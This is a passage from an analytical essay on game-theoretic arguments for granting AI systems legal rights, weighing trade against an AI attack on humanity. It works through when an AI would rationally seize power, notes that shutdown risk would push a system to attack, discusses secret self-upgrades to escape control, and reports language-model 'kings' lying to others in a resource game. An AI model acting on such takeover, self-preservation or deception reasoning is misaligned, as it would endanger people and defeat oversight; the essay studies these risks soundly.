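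This peace is also fragile. The AI systems must get more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans must get more than 3,000 from exploiting them, so the two sides together need more than 4,000. The total available equals the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent. If that payoff falls from 5,000 to 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can solve it. It is a little odd that peace becomes harder to secure when attacking yields less, and this is a good reason not to read too much into the particular numbers.

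Salib and Goldstein's more general objection is that such rights aren't credible. Everything these rights give AI systems comes from humans, so humans would always have a reason to take it back, especially if they expected the systems to become more powerful. AI systems that foresaw this would have the same reason to attack as they would without the rights.

### Three units at a time

A contract to sell goods is more credible than a contract not to attack, because a sale leaves both sides better off. A court can enforce a contract for goods, but it couldn't enforce a contract not to attack. Suppose a court makes anyone who breaks a contract in the goods game compensate the other party. If one party cheats, each now gets 2 after legal costs, whereas before the cheat got 5 and the other party got nothing. Keeping the contract is now better whatever the other party does, so both keep it and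 get 3. An AI system might sell a vaccine design for computing time, and then sell another.

Salib and Goldstein combine this game with the choice to attack. In each round, either side can trade or attack. Trade leads to another round, while an attack ends the game and sets each side's total at the figure in the original table. At 3 a round, trade brings in 5,001 after 1,667 rounds, slightly more than a successful attack would.

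War remains an equilibrium alongside trade, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The game has therefore become a stag hunt. After 1,667 rounds, trading yields only slightly more than attacking, and only for a side that is almost certain the other will trade too. With more rounds, trading can be the better choice even for a less confident side.

| Rounds of trade | Total from trade | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
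|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to continue for much longer than this, which is why they think rational players would choose peace.

Their model underestimates the value of peace in one respect. In the original game, a side at peace got 3,000 from using its own resources, but the combined game counts only the gains from trade. If each trader also kept its 3,000, trade would need to add only 2,000 to match a successful attack, which would take 667 rounds.

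But the model also makes peace look more secure than it is, because it fixes the attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when the attack comes. Under that assumption, a system that had already earned 6,000 from trade would lose 1,000 by attacking. It's hard to see why victory would cancel the benefits of computing time the system had already used. If an attacker keeps what it has earned, only future trade gives it a reason to hold back, however long it has already traded.

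### The three-round version

The appendix to Salib and Goldstein's paper shows how the argument works with smaller numbers and only three rounds. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a total of 10, and if both sides attack, each gets 2. A round in which both honour their contract adds 4 for each side, and a round in which both break it adds 1. If only one breaks it, that side gains 2 and the other 3. Three rounds of honoured contracts give each side 12, more than the 10 from attacking. Working backwards from the last round, Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides should trade from the start.

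The margin is small. If both sides broke their contract in the first round, they could reach at most 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so they would attack instead.

Mutual attack is an equilibrium here as well. Salib and Goldstein rule it out using risk dominance, a standard that compares the expected payoffs of each action when the other player is equally likely to trade or attack. With their payoffs, trading is worth half of 12, and attacking is worth half of 10 plus half of 2. Both equal 6, so the test produces a tie. Slightly larger gains from trade would break the tie in favour of peace.

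The result also depends on the rule that an attack sets the total. Suppose instead that an attacker keeps its earlier earnings and adds the 10. A side that had earned 8 in the first two rounds would end up with 12 by trading in the last round and 18 by attacking, so both sides would attack. In the second round, each side would therefore expect 6 if it traded, 4 from the trade and 2 from the war that followed, but 10 if it attacked immediately. The same is true in the first round, so the war would start at once. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game without a fixed number of rounds, and this version of their example shows why.

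### How much the future has to count

In a game with no fixed end, the attacker compares the prize with the present value of all future trade. With a discount factor of d, trade worth 3 a round has a present value of 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model, saying in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds. That is correct above the threshold. At d = 0.9995, for example, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. Below the threshold, distant rounds are worth so little that the total value of trade never reaches 5,000. At d = 0.99, an endless series of trades is worth only 300.

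How demanding the threshold is depends on how often the two sides trade.

| Length of a round | Lowest yearly discount factor at which trade wins | Equivalent interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9994 | 0.06% |
| One week | 0.97 | 3% |
| One day | 0.80 | 24% |

With yearly rounds, almost any impatience leads to an attack. A party that discounted the future at 5 percent a year would value the trade at 63. With daily rounds, the same party would value it at about 22,400 and would have no reason to attack.

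But frequent trade helps in this model only because every round is worth 3, however short it is. Daily rounds bring in 1,095 a year, more than a fifth of the prize, while yearly rounds bring in 3. Dividing one yearly delivery into 365 daily ones would hardly change its value, so it wouldn't make anyone safer. Safety depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with everything the attacker could seize. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the trade has to be worth almost 5 percent of the prize every year to deter an attack.

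That makes the premise easier to judge in particular cases. A customer who spends heavily at a small shop may easily meet the condition, but a party that could take over all the world's land and power stations would need to gain an enormous amount from trade each year to meet it.

The discount factor must also reflect the chance that a system won't survive to benefit from future trade. With daily rounds and a discount rate of 5 percent, a system would do better to attack now if it thought its chance of being shut down or replaced within a year was above about 16 percent. Salib and Goldstein observe that software companies routinely replace old versions of their products. Protection from deletion may therefore matter more to their argument than they suggest, because it would give AI systems a longer future in which to trade. Their proposal includes the right to sue for damage, which would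 provide some of that protection.

### When the stronger side wins any war

In Salib and Goldstein's model the two sides are equally strong, and each can lose everything if the other attacks first. Suppose instead that one side wins every war, whoever starts it. The stronger side's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Weaker side attacks | Weaker side trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
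| **Stronger side trades** | 5,000, 0 | 3/(1 − d), 3/(1 − d) |

The weaker side never gains by attacking, so it trades. The stronger side isn't afraid of being attacked, so it only compares the 5,000 it gets from attacking with the 3/(1 − d) it gets from continued trade. It trades if trade is worth more and attacks if trade is worth less, whatever it expects the weaker side to do. The game is therefore no longer a stag hunt.

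This affects what humans could do to prevent a war. In a stag hunt, they can make peace more likely by showing that they intend to cooperate, and Salib and Goldstein see this as one of the main purposes of giving AI systems rights. A system that could win any war wouldn't need that reassurance, and it would leave humans alone only if trading with them were worth more to it than fighting them.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* derives a similar condition in a game where humans can strike first or trust the AI system. If the system expects to gain at least as much from confrontation as from peace, conflict is the only equilibrium. If it expects to gain less from confrontation, it cooperates when humans trust it.

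A smaller lead could make the stronger side more nervous. Suppose it would get 4,000 from a war in which both sides attacked, but could still lose everything to a surprise attack. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000, it would trade only if it were at least 80 percent confident that the other side would too. Between equals, 50 percent would be enough. Reassurance would still help in that case, but the stronger side would need more of it than an equal would.

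### Investing what was seized

The model treats the prize as a fixed sum that the gains from trade can eventually exceed. But a victor could use captured factories and computers to produce more. If 5,000 units of captured property yield 0.06 percent a round, the victor earns 3 units a round, as much as it would from trade, and still owns the property. If the yield is any higher, trade never catches up, even if the trader also invests everything it earns.

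This is the same threshold as before, because a party that can invest at a high return has good reason to discount later income. With daily rounds, the threshold is a return of about 24 percent a year. Few investors today could count on that, but an economy in which machines built more machines might grow much faster. If capital doubled every year, daily trade worth 3 would have a present value of about 1,600, less than a third of the prize.

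The gains from trade might also grow. If the gains from each round grew as fast as capital, trade would be worth more than the prize after 1,667 rounds, as it is without discounting. When capital doubles every year, the gains from daily trade have to grow by about 61 percent a year to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein might expect such growth, because they think that as a system becomes more capable, its time becomes more valuable and it has more reason to delegate work to humans. But the number of people and the hours they can work would grow slowly. Most of the increase would have to come from higher prices for each person's work, and a system with abundant capital would have a strong incentive to find a substitute.

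### How far the incentives last

Salib and Goldstein consider three levels of AI power in reply to the worry that rights would make AI systems more dangerous. Humans can control low-power systems with or without rights. High-power systems can reliably overpower humanity, and if those are the first systems humans consider for rights, the decision won't matter, because "We are dead either way." Rights can make a difference only for systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein expect war with such systems to come quickly if they have no rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

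They accept that a delay could be dangerous. A moderately powerful system might use its rights to grow rich, become a high-power system, and attack when humans could no longer win. But they think rights would reduce the risk overall, because such an attack would happen only if several conditions held at once.

That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that war would come anyway. Suppose that without rights the chance of war is 60 percent and humans would lose half of such wars, so their risk of defeat is 30 percent. If rights cut the chance of war to 35 percent but meant that humans always lost, the risk of defeat would rise to 35 percent. These figures are invented, and with different ones rights could greatly reduce the risk. Peace without rights is at least possible if the starting point is a stag hunt, which Salib and Goldstein think it may be.

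Salib and Goldstein also argue that the incentives to trade would last until AI systems became extremely powerful. To ignore the losses from war, a system would need cheap weapons that killed humans without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too quickly for humans to destroy their own resources in response. To ignore the benefits of trade, it would need to have no use for human labour, even to free its own time. More power could sometimes even help preserve trade. For example, a system that was short of energy might invent working fusion reactors and no longer compete with humans for energy. However, they concede that at the limit of AI power, "no human-AI cooperation is possible".

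A system could attack before it reached that limit. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of seizing 5,000, and would lose 500 on average from the fighting and the risk of defeat. Its expected gain from attacking is 4,250. If trade brings it 100 a year and it discounts the future at 5 percent, trade is worth 2,100. The system would attack, even though it would risk defeat, suffer substantial losses and give up a valuable trading partner. Salib and Goldstein agree that the decision depends on comparing the two totals. But they describe an AI that would lose almost nothing in a war or gain almost nothing from trade, which makes the danger seem further away than their own reasoning implies.

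### Duties, and when to grant rights

Salib and Goldstein want to attach duties to the rights. An AI system with property and contracts has something to lose, so fines and bans can influence its behaviour. The law could forbid it from improving its own abilities without human oversight, or from spending its money on weapons and political influence. The system might also have to report how it uses computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. They would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves freely, or a general right to privacy.

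Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty for a violation on how much it helped the system to escape human control. Ordinary damages wouldn't be enough, because a violation may harm nobody at first. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 5,000 to a system, and a secret upgrade raises its chance of success by 1 percentage point. The upgrade is then worth 50. If regulators detect one in five such upgrades, the fine has to be more than 250 to deter them. A system earning 1,095 a year from trade could pay that and would have good reason to avoid it, but the fine wouldn't much deter a system earning 3 a year, which couldn't pay it. Even a rich system would be deterred only while somebody could still collect the fine.

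Humans could also try to keep up with AI systems. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to discourage an attack. One that would stop a takeover half the time would halve the expected gain from attempting one. People could also learn skills that complement AI systems, although they might have to retrain within years instead of decades.

Salib and Goldstein think it is safer to grant rights too early than too late. Humans could keep everything that a weak AI system produced, so agreeing to give up some of the gains would show that they were sincere. The best time to grant the rights might be as soon as AI systems can use them for their own benefit. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the rule in most US states that children can cancel contracts they sign, which protects them from bad bargains.

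Early rights might be hard to withdraw if something went wrong, but Salib and Goldstein think humans would unite to withdraw them after a frightening attack. This is reassuring for humans but weakens the signal, because a peaceful AI system could lose its rights after an attack by a different one. Their best answer is that humans would have their own reasons to keep trading. Foreign companies and non-citizens usually keep their property in countries where they can't vote, partly because a government that taxed it all away would lose their business.

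Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI companies would offer to trade with their systems without a change in the law, even if trade is very valuable. Judges are unlikely to enforce a contract on behalf of a system that the law treats as property, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete system its own bank account. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview about the proposal, covers whether companies could profit from AI systems with rights. A company that has to let a system keep part of its earnings has less reason to build it, and may prefer to build one without rights in another country.

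### Other proposals for AI rights

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems permanent legal ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist. It applies this proposal to superintelligence, while Salib and Goldstein focus on systems of moderate power. It raises the objection that a superintelligent system might accept the arrangement while it was useful and abandon it once its rights were secure. One of its replies is that AI systems would want the arrangement because it would protect them from each other as well as from humans.

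Secure ownership would make a system more confident that it had a future, which would raise its discount factor and so the value it places on future trade. But it would also limit the penalties for breaking the rules, because if nobody could take away a system's weights or essential computing power, a regulator could threaten only its other property. A system with few other possessions would have little to lose.

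Legal scholars have also considered whether rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that they might not, since an AI system can go offline temporarily without permanent harm. It adds that courts already balance competing rights, for instance when they limit free speech to prevent hate speech. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes handling such conflicts with principles from human rights law, including due process. These proposals would make rights less risky for humans, but they would also leave the AI system unsure how long a shutdown would last and who would decide. A system that expected never to be switched on again would face the original prisoner's dilemma.

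*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites research on how genes moved from the ancestors of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, into the chromosomes of their hosts. Those ancestors were free-living bacteria, and the exchange between them and their hosts has lasted for more than a billion years. But mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. Humans who traded with a much more capable partner for long enough might similarly become unable to manage without it, and so lose any power to refuse its terms.

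## Experiments and simulations with unequal players

Nobody can yet test directly how humans would fare against a much more powerful trading partner, so researchers have put people, simulated agents and language models in unequal positions in small games. The games differ in what the stronger player can do to the weaker ones and in whether it needs them. No game lets a player kill the others or permanently conquer their land, and the human participants risk only a little money. The games therefore provide better evidence about how players use a limited advantage than about what would restrain a player with an overwhelming one.

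### Unequal wealth without the power to take

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies players who differ in wealth and productivity but cannot take anything from each other. In each round, players receive an income (the endowment) and decide how much of it to put into a common fund. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and splits the total equally. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, a contribution of 10 becomes 16 and gives each player 8. The contributor loses 2 and the other player gains 8, so each player would rather keep their money, but both do better if both contribute than if neither does.

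Repetition can make contributing worthwhile, as in the folk theorem, because a player who stops may lose the other's contributions. Suppose a player has endowment e and productivity r, and its partner has endowment E and productivity R. Full cooperation can last only if, for each player,

δ × RE/2 ≥ (1 − r/2) × e,

where δ is the chance of another round. The left side is what the player can expect from its partner's next contribution, and the right side is what it saves by keeping its own endowment now.

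Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations online, with about 40 pairs of people in each. The last column below shows the formula's result for their figures.

| Type of inequality | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest chance of another round that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 25% |
| Endowment only | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 75% |
| Productivity only | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 37% |
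| Richer player is more productive | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 23% |
| Richer player is less productive | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | Impossible |

People behaved much as the theory predicts. Pairs in which the richer player was also more productive created the largest surplus. Most of these richer players gave the same fraction of their endowment as their partner, even though that meant giving three times as much. Richer players who were less productive than their partner often matched only the amount the partner gave, and cooperation quickly broke down.

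This is somewhat encouraging for relations with a party that is both richer and more productive, as a very capable AI system might be. But extreme inequality prevents cooperation in every version of the game. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation becomes impossible once one of them has more than 80 percent of the total endowment. If the richer player has a productivity of 1.9 and the poorer one 1.3, the limit rises to about 93 percent. Beyond these limits, the poorer player has too little to withhold, so the richer one does better without the poorer one's cooperation.

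### When both sides can arm

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side gains on the richer one by fighting harder. In 24 experimental sessions, 279 people divided their resources between producing income and fighting over it. The results supported the paradox.

In the experiments, people's choices were overwhelmingly closer to the equilibrium, in which both sides waste resources on fighting, than to full cooperation. People cooperated somewhat more when they kept the same partner, and more in the sixteenth round than on average across the session.

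The richer player in this experiment had a lead in resources, not in weapons, and it could not get rid of the poorer one.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested whether people with different fighting strengths reach the peaceful deals available to them according to bargaining theory. The balance of power did not affect how often they fought when a proposal came from outside, as if from a mediator, but when they chose their own demands, conflict was more likely if one side was much stronger.

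Herbst and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what the other side will demand. Two equally strong players can easily settle on half each. If one player has a 70 percent chance of winning, it is less obvious whether that player should get 50, 60 or 70 percent, and the two may fight if their demands add up to more than the prize. A mediator may therefore help most when power is unequal, provided the stronger side has a reason to accept one.

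### The power to replace a partner

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which German students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 rounds and the stronger player could replace partners. Two players earned 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 50 cents.

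One student in each group played separately against two others. In 29 of the 46 groups, this student could also replace one partner every ten rounds with a third student, who earned nothing while waiting. This stronger player could therefore do without any particular partner, but still needed two. Hilbe compared this to "a boss firing and replacing an employee" in the Max Planck Society press release *A wolf in sheep's clothing*.

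Hilbe and colleagues counted a stronger player as an extortioner if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still ensured that the partner who cooperated more earned more. By this definition, 13 of the 29 students who could replace a partner were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who couldn't. The table gives average earnings per game, in cents.

| | Stronger player | Weaker players |
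|---|---|---|
| No power to replace partners | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Power to replace, no extortion | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Power to replace, extortion | 27.1 | 16.1 |

Extortion mainly moved money from the weaker player to the stronger one. It hardly changed their combined earnings, which were 43.2 cents a game with extortion and 44.2 cents without it. Extortioners still earned less on average than the 30 cents a game they would have got from steady mutual cooperation.

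Weaker players had good reason to give in. Those who cooperated half the time or less had a 51 percent chance of being replaced at each opportunity, compared with 17 percent for the others. The few who tried to resist an extortioner were usually replaced soon afterwards. The power to replace partners increased cooperation overall, so an observer who counted only cooperative moves would have thought inequality had improved relations.

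More than half of the students with this power didn't become extortioners. Their restraint may not carry over to AI systems or to much larger stakes.

Extortion was less successful in an earlier experiment in which people couldn't lose their place for resisting. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. Many punished the extortioner by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this also lowered their own earnings. The extortioner still earned more than the participant, but less than a generous player would have.

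This kind of punishment can fail when players are rewarded for finishing ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paid a bonus to whichever player had the higher final score. Extortioners then refused to change their behaviour, and their partners gave in. The result suggests that punishment may also fail between rivals who expect a current lead to bring them more power later.

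Direct threats can also work better than theory predicts. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an experiment in which one player repeatedly demanded money from another and could punish a refusal. In theory, the first player should never punish, so the second should never pay. But most victims paid, and punishment became more frequent and more severe as players gained experience. The stronger player wanted only the other's money, so the game is closer to tribute than to trade.

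### When the weak can choose whom to deal with

The weak may be better protected if they can choose their partners. *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulated groups of individuals ranked by fighting ability, usually 20 to a group. In each round, every individual visits another, and the two compete for a resource. Each plays either hawk (aggressive) or dove (peaceful). The table gives the payoffs in the main simulations, with the stronger individual's first.

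| | Weaker plays hawk | Weaker plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger plays hawk** | f, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| **Stronger plays dove** | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Here f is what the stronger individual gets from a fight. If f is 0, the fight leaves both with nothing. If f is 1, the stronger individual gets as much by fighting as it would if its opponent gave in. When f is above 0.4, a sure winner does better by playing hawk, whatever its opponent does.

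The individuals learn by repeating choices that have paid off. When fighting ability matters little, they settle on a convention that avoids fights, such as visitors playing hawk and hosts playing dove. If they meet at random and f rises above 0.4, the strongest individual abandons the convention and always plays hawk. At about 0.7 the convention breaks down completely, with the stronger half of the group always playing hawk and the weaker half always playing dove.

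If individuals can learn whom to visit, the convention survives however large f is. They stop visiting the bullies, who play hawk even at home, and visit weaker individuals who will give in. Foley and colleagues found that the lower-ranked individuals then earn more than the higher-ranked ones because they receive more visitors. For example, a bully whom nobody visits earns 1 a round from its own visit, while a weak individual that earns the same from its visit and gives in to three visitors earns 2.2.

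The weak do well partly because the model makes bullying fairly harmless. A host who gives in to an aggressive visitor still gets 0.4, and nobody can lose anything they already own. If the host lost 0.4 in each such visit instead, the popular host in the example would end with −0.2, while the bully would still have 1. Players can choose not to visit a bully, but they can't refuse its visits. The bully needs the others because all income in the model comes from meetings.

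Foley and colleagues also ran a version in which rank depends on past earnings. Power then moves around the group rather than building up with the strong. A popular host becomes rich, rises in rank and starts to play hawk at home. Others stop visiting, so its income falls behind theirs, it drops in rank, and it learns to give in again. In the long run, every individual spends about the same amount of time at each rank, and inequality disappears.

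This equality depends on bullies losing income when others avoid them. A conqueror living off captured factories would lose much less. Foley and colleagues also point out that the cycles become extremely long if individuals are slow to change partners, and that their model assumes bullies can't put general obstacles in others' way. A ruler who could stop people from leaving, as the stationary bandit has reason to do, would remove the protection of partner choice.

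### A king over a shared resource

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives language models the roles of rulers and subjects. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, they decide how much to take, and whatever they leave doubles, up to the original $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. Together they can therefore take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it.

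An agent earns a third of a point for each dollar it takes. Each dollar left in the pool earns all four agents a quarter of a point. Taking a dollar therefore gives the agent a slight gain in the current round, but the group loses.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the other versions, one agent has one or more of the powers below. Borah compared each of these with the equal version, averaging across eleven models.

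| What the powerful agent can do | Fall in survival rate | Fall in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A boss sees what the others take before choosing, but has the same $30 limit | 34.5% | 19.9% |
| A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left | 72.7% | 51.7% |
| A king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool | 87.3% | 61.4% |

The survival rate is the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Efficiency compares the total amount taken with $720, or $60 a round for 12 rounds. Agents who take less than is safe score lower on efficiency even if they earn more, so it doesn't measure welfare. When all agents were equal, for example, copies of GPT-4o earned 1,052 points with an efficiency of 0.81, while copies of Llama-3.3-70B earned 920 with perfect efficiency.

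Two models sustained the pool in every run with a king who couldn't lie. Gemini-3.1-Flash was the most restrained, taking on average 15.2 percent of what the others had left. GPT-4o took 29.7 percent, and in the run that Borah illustrates, it took a large share only in the last round, when no later rounds depended on the pool.

Neither model reliably showed restraint once the king could lie. GPT-4o's pool survived in 60 percent of runs, and Borah's averages imply that Gemini's never lasted all 12 rounds. In the six models that Borah examined more closely, kings misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

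Much of the destruction harmed the kings too. GPT-4o-mini's king took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which destroyed the pool and earned the king only about 25 points. That was about 90 percent less than in the equal version, where each copy of the same model averaged 258 points over the whole game.

A far-sighted king would wait until the last round to take everything. Suppose the other three players take $60 a round and leave $60. The king earns 15 points in a round by leaving all of it and 20 by taking all of it. Taking everything in the first round ends the game with 20 points, while waiting until the last round earns a total of 185. The collapses are better evidence of short-sightedness than of a conflict between the ruler's interests and the survival of the resource. A more capable king might preserve the pool for as long as it was useful and then take everything.

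The models did not fail simply because they misunderstood the rules. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet it still destroyed the pool as king. When Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names in tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, their behaviour hardly changed. However, nine of the eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may act differently.

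Sharing a pool also differs from trading. Unlike trading partners, the king's subjects supply nothing and only take from a pool that would regrow without them. If they stopped taking their $60 a round, a king who left the pool alone would earn 30 points a round instead of 15. The king would therefore be better off without its subjects. Its restraint protects the resource, and the subjects benefit only because they can use it too.

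Borah based the simulation on a 2011 experiment with people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Their game lasted one round, so kings had no future income to protect. Even so, human kings took an average of only $18.16 from the shared pool, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in their first round. Llama-3.3-70B's kings took $60.

In another version of the human experiment, each person started with $30 of their own and decided how much to put into a group fund. The possible payoffs were the same as with the shared pool, but kings took an average of only 63 cents. People seemed much less willing to take money that had recently belonged to someone else. Each version had only 19 groups, but the difference suggests that ownership can restrain a powerful person even when nobody enforces it.

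In a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which Borah describes, language-model agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute to a common good. Models built for step-by-step reasoning more often avoided paying for punishment and benefited from others' contributions. No agent in that study could seize the whole resource. In Borah's simulation, the subjects couldn't punish the king or discuss with one another how to resist.

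## Law, coalitions and rivalry among the strong

The kings in Borah's simulation faced no rivals of equal strength. If several parties are strong, each has to protect its property from the others, and the rules they adopt to do so might also protect weaker parties. This matters because the argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful assumes, as its fifth premise, that some enforcer or balance of power protects property.

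### One law for everyone

The economist Robin Hanson makes the hopeful case in *Prefer law to values*, a blog post about future robots. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for cheap goods, protection from theft and violence, and people who valued their skills. They would care much less about the inhabitants' answers to surveys about values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way, at least until robots become vastly more capable than humans. After that, people would be more like retirees choosing a country. They would have little work to sell, so they would depend on the robots respecting their property. He expects they could live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans.

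A related post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people with different values. The parties only need to be able to predict each other's behaviour and translate each other's languages.

It's less obvious why the robots would keep applying their law to humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

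1. No party is stronger than all the others combined.
2. Without law, the strongest coalition can rob everyone else, and the fighting makes the group as a whole poorer.
3. The parties therefore commit themselves to helping the victim whenever one of them tries to rob another.
4. Anyone who wants to break this commitment has to recruit a majority in secret, and any of the recruits might report the plot.
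5. A successful robbery would make the next one easier to organise, so many members of the majority would fear becoming victims later.
6. The majority therefore leaves even powerless parties alone.

None of these steps requires the strong to be kind. But the post acknowledges that compassion may be part of why people don't rob the elderly, so the safety of the elderly is weak evidence about how AI systems would behave.

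Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* relies on the fifth step to argue that seizing property would be unattractive even if it were easy. According to his interviewer's summary in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi thinks property rights have been so useful throughout history that very capable AI systems would want them too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much risk to themselves would deter the strong from robbing the weak. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems each own property worth 100, and humans own property worth 20 in total. If the systems rob the humans and share the proceeds equally, each gains 2. A system should refuse to take part if it thinks the robbery would raise its own chance of losing everything later by more than 2 percentage points. If humans owned 200, each system would gain 20, and the added risk would have to be more than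 20 points. The weak are therefore safer when they own less, because a smaller risk is enough to deter the strong.

### A rule that leaves out only the weak

Each AI system fears being robbed next because it doesn't know who the next victim will be. All of them would be at risk if the robbery set a precedent for robbing any unpopular minority, but perhaps not if the precedent covered only humans. If each of the ten systems thought the robbery raised its own risk by only half a percentage point, it would gain 2 and expect to lose 0.5.

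*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) makes this objection directly, arguing that AI systems could coordinate with each other without including humans. It also questions whether AI systems will form a society that needs law. One system might get far enough ahead to dominate its competitors, or several might merge or build a single successor that pursued a combination of their goals. The first step of the argument, that AI systems will need law among themselves, would then fail.

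*Might law save us from uncaring AI* recognises that an obvious dividing line between the groups is dangerous. Each member of the stronger group would expect the others to join in robbing the weaker group, so nobody would need to organise a secret plot. Afterwards, the stronger group's members would have less reason to fear another robbery, because the first would look like a special case. The post therefore recommends blurring the line with many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and robot, and trade and friendship between the groups. It also warns against giving the groups different laws.

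That advice conflicts with some other proposals for keeping the peace. The separate territory that Goldstein suggested for AI systems would make it obvious who belonged to which side, and the special duties that Salib and Goldstein want to impose on AI systems would create a separate legal category. Those duties may still be worthwhile, because a system that can secretly improve itself is a more immediate danger than a visible legal distinction.

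American history supports the objection. In the nineteenth century, courts protected settlers' land from other settlers while reducing the rights of Native nations. Taking Native land didn't make settlers fear for their own titles, because they could see that the policy didn't apply to them. The government turned much of that land into secure property for settlers.

Readers of *Prefer law to values* raised two more objections in the comments. One asked why people who could build robots to obey the law wouldn't give them other good values as well. This is a fair point about robots designed to obey, but it doesn't apply to robots that obey because they fear one another. The other argued that any such law must prevent one party from gaining all the power, which might be possible if many AI systems competed with each other.

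### Pillage games

Coalitional game theory can show more precisely when rivalry among the strong helps the weak. A coalition is any group of players who act together, and an allocation is a division of the available goods among all the players. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition is both able and willing to overturn.

In the pillage games of Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), a coalition can always rob a less powerful one and loses nothing by doing so. These games resemble the jungle model described earlier, except that weaker players can combine against a stronger one. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) studies a version in which players differ in strength, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' strength and wealth. A coalition can change the allocation if the players who would gain are together more powerful than those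 who would lose. Players who would neither gain nor lose stay out of it.

Kerber and colleagues prove that with three or more players, the core can contain only two kinds of allocation:

- One player owns everything. This is in the core if that player's strength plus the total wealth is at least as large as the combined strength of all the others.
- Two players share everything in a way that makes them equally powerful. This is in the core only if all the other players have no strength at all.

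No allocation in the core gives anything to a third player.

Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 10, 5 and 1, and the goods are worth 0.6 in the same units. If A owns everything, its power is 10.6 and B and C have a combined power of 6, so A can keep everything. From any other starting point, A can take whatever B and C own, because their combined power is at most 6.6. The core contains only the allocation in which A owns everything, and C's strength makes no difference.

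Now suppose A, B and C have strengths 5, 5 and 1. Any two players can defeat the third, so C can decide a fight between A and B. The table shows one possible series of robberies.

| A's goods | B's goods | C's goods | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | B and C rob A, with a power of 6 against 5.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A robs C, with 5 against 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | A and C rob B, with 6.3 against 5.3 |
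| 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | B robs C, with 5 against 1.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | B and C rob A, with 6.15 against 5.45 |

For every possible allocation, some coalition can overturn it, so the core is empty. C is a useful ally in three of the five robberies, but it can't keep what it wins. When A robs C in the second row, B keeps its 0.3, so it has no reason to intervene.

C's influence also depends on the total amount of wealth. If the goods were worth 1 instead of 0.6, A would have a power of 6 once it owned everything, and B and C together could only equal that. The core would then contain two allocations, one in which A owns everything and one in which B does, because either owner would be strong enough to defend the goods against the other two.

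### Expectations and the balance of power

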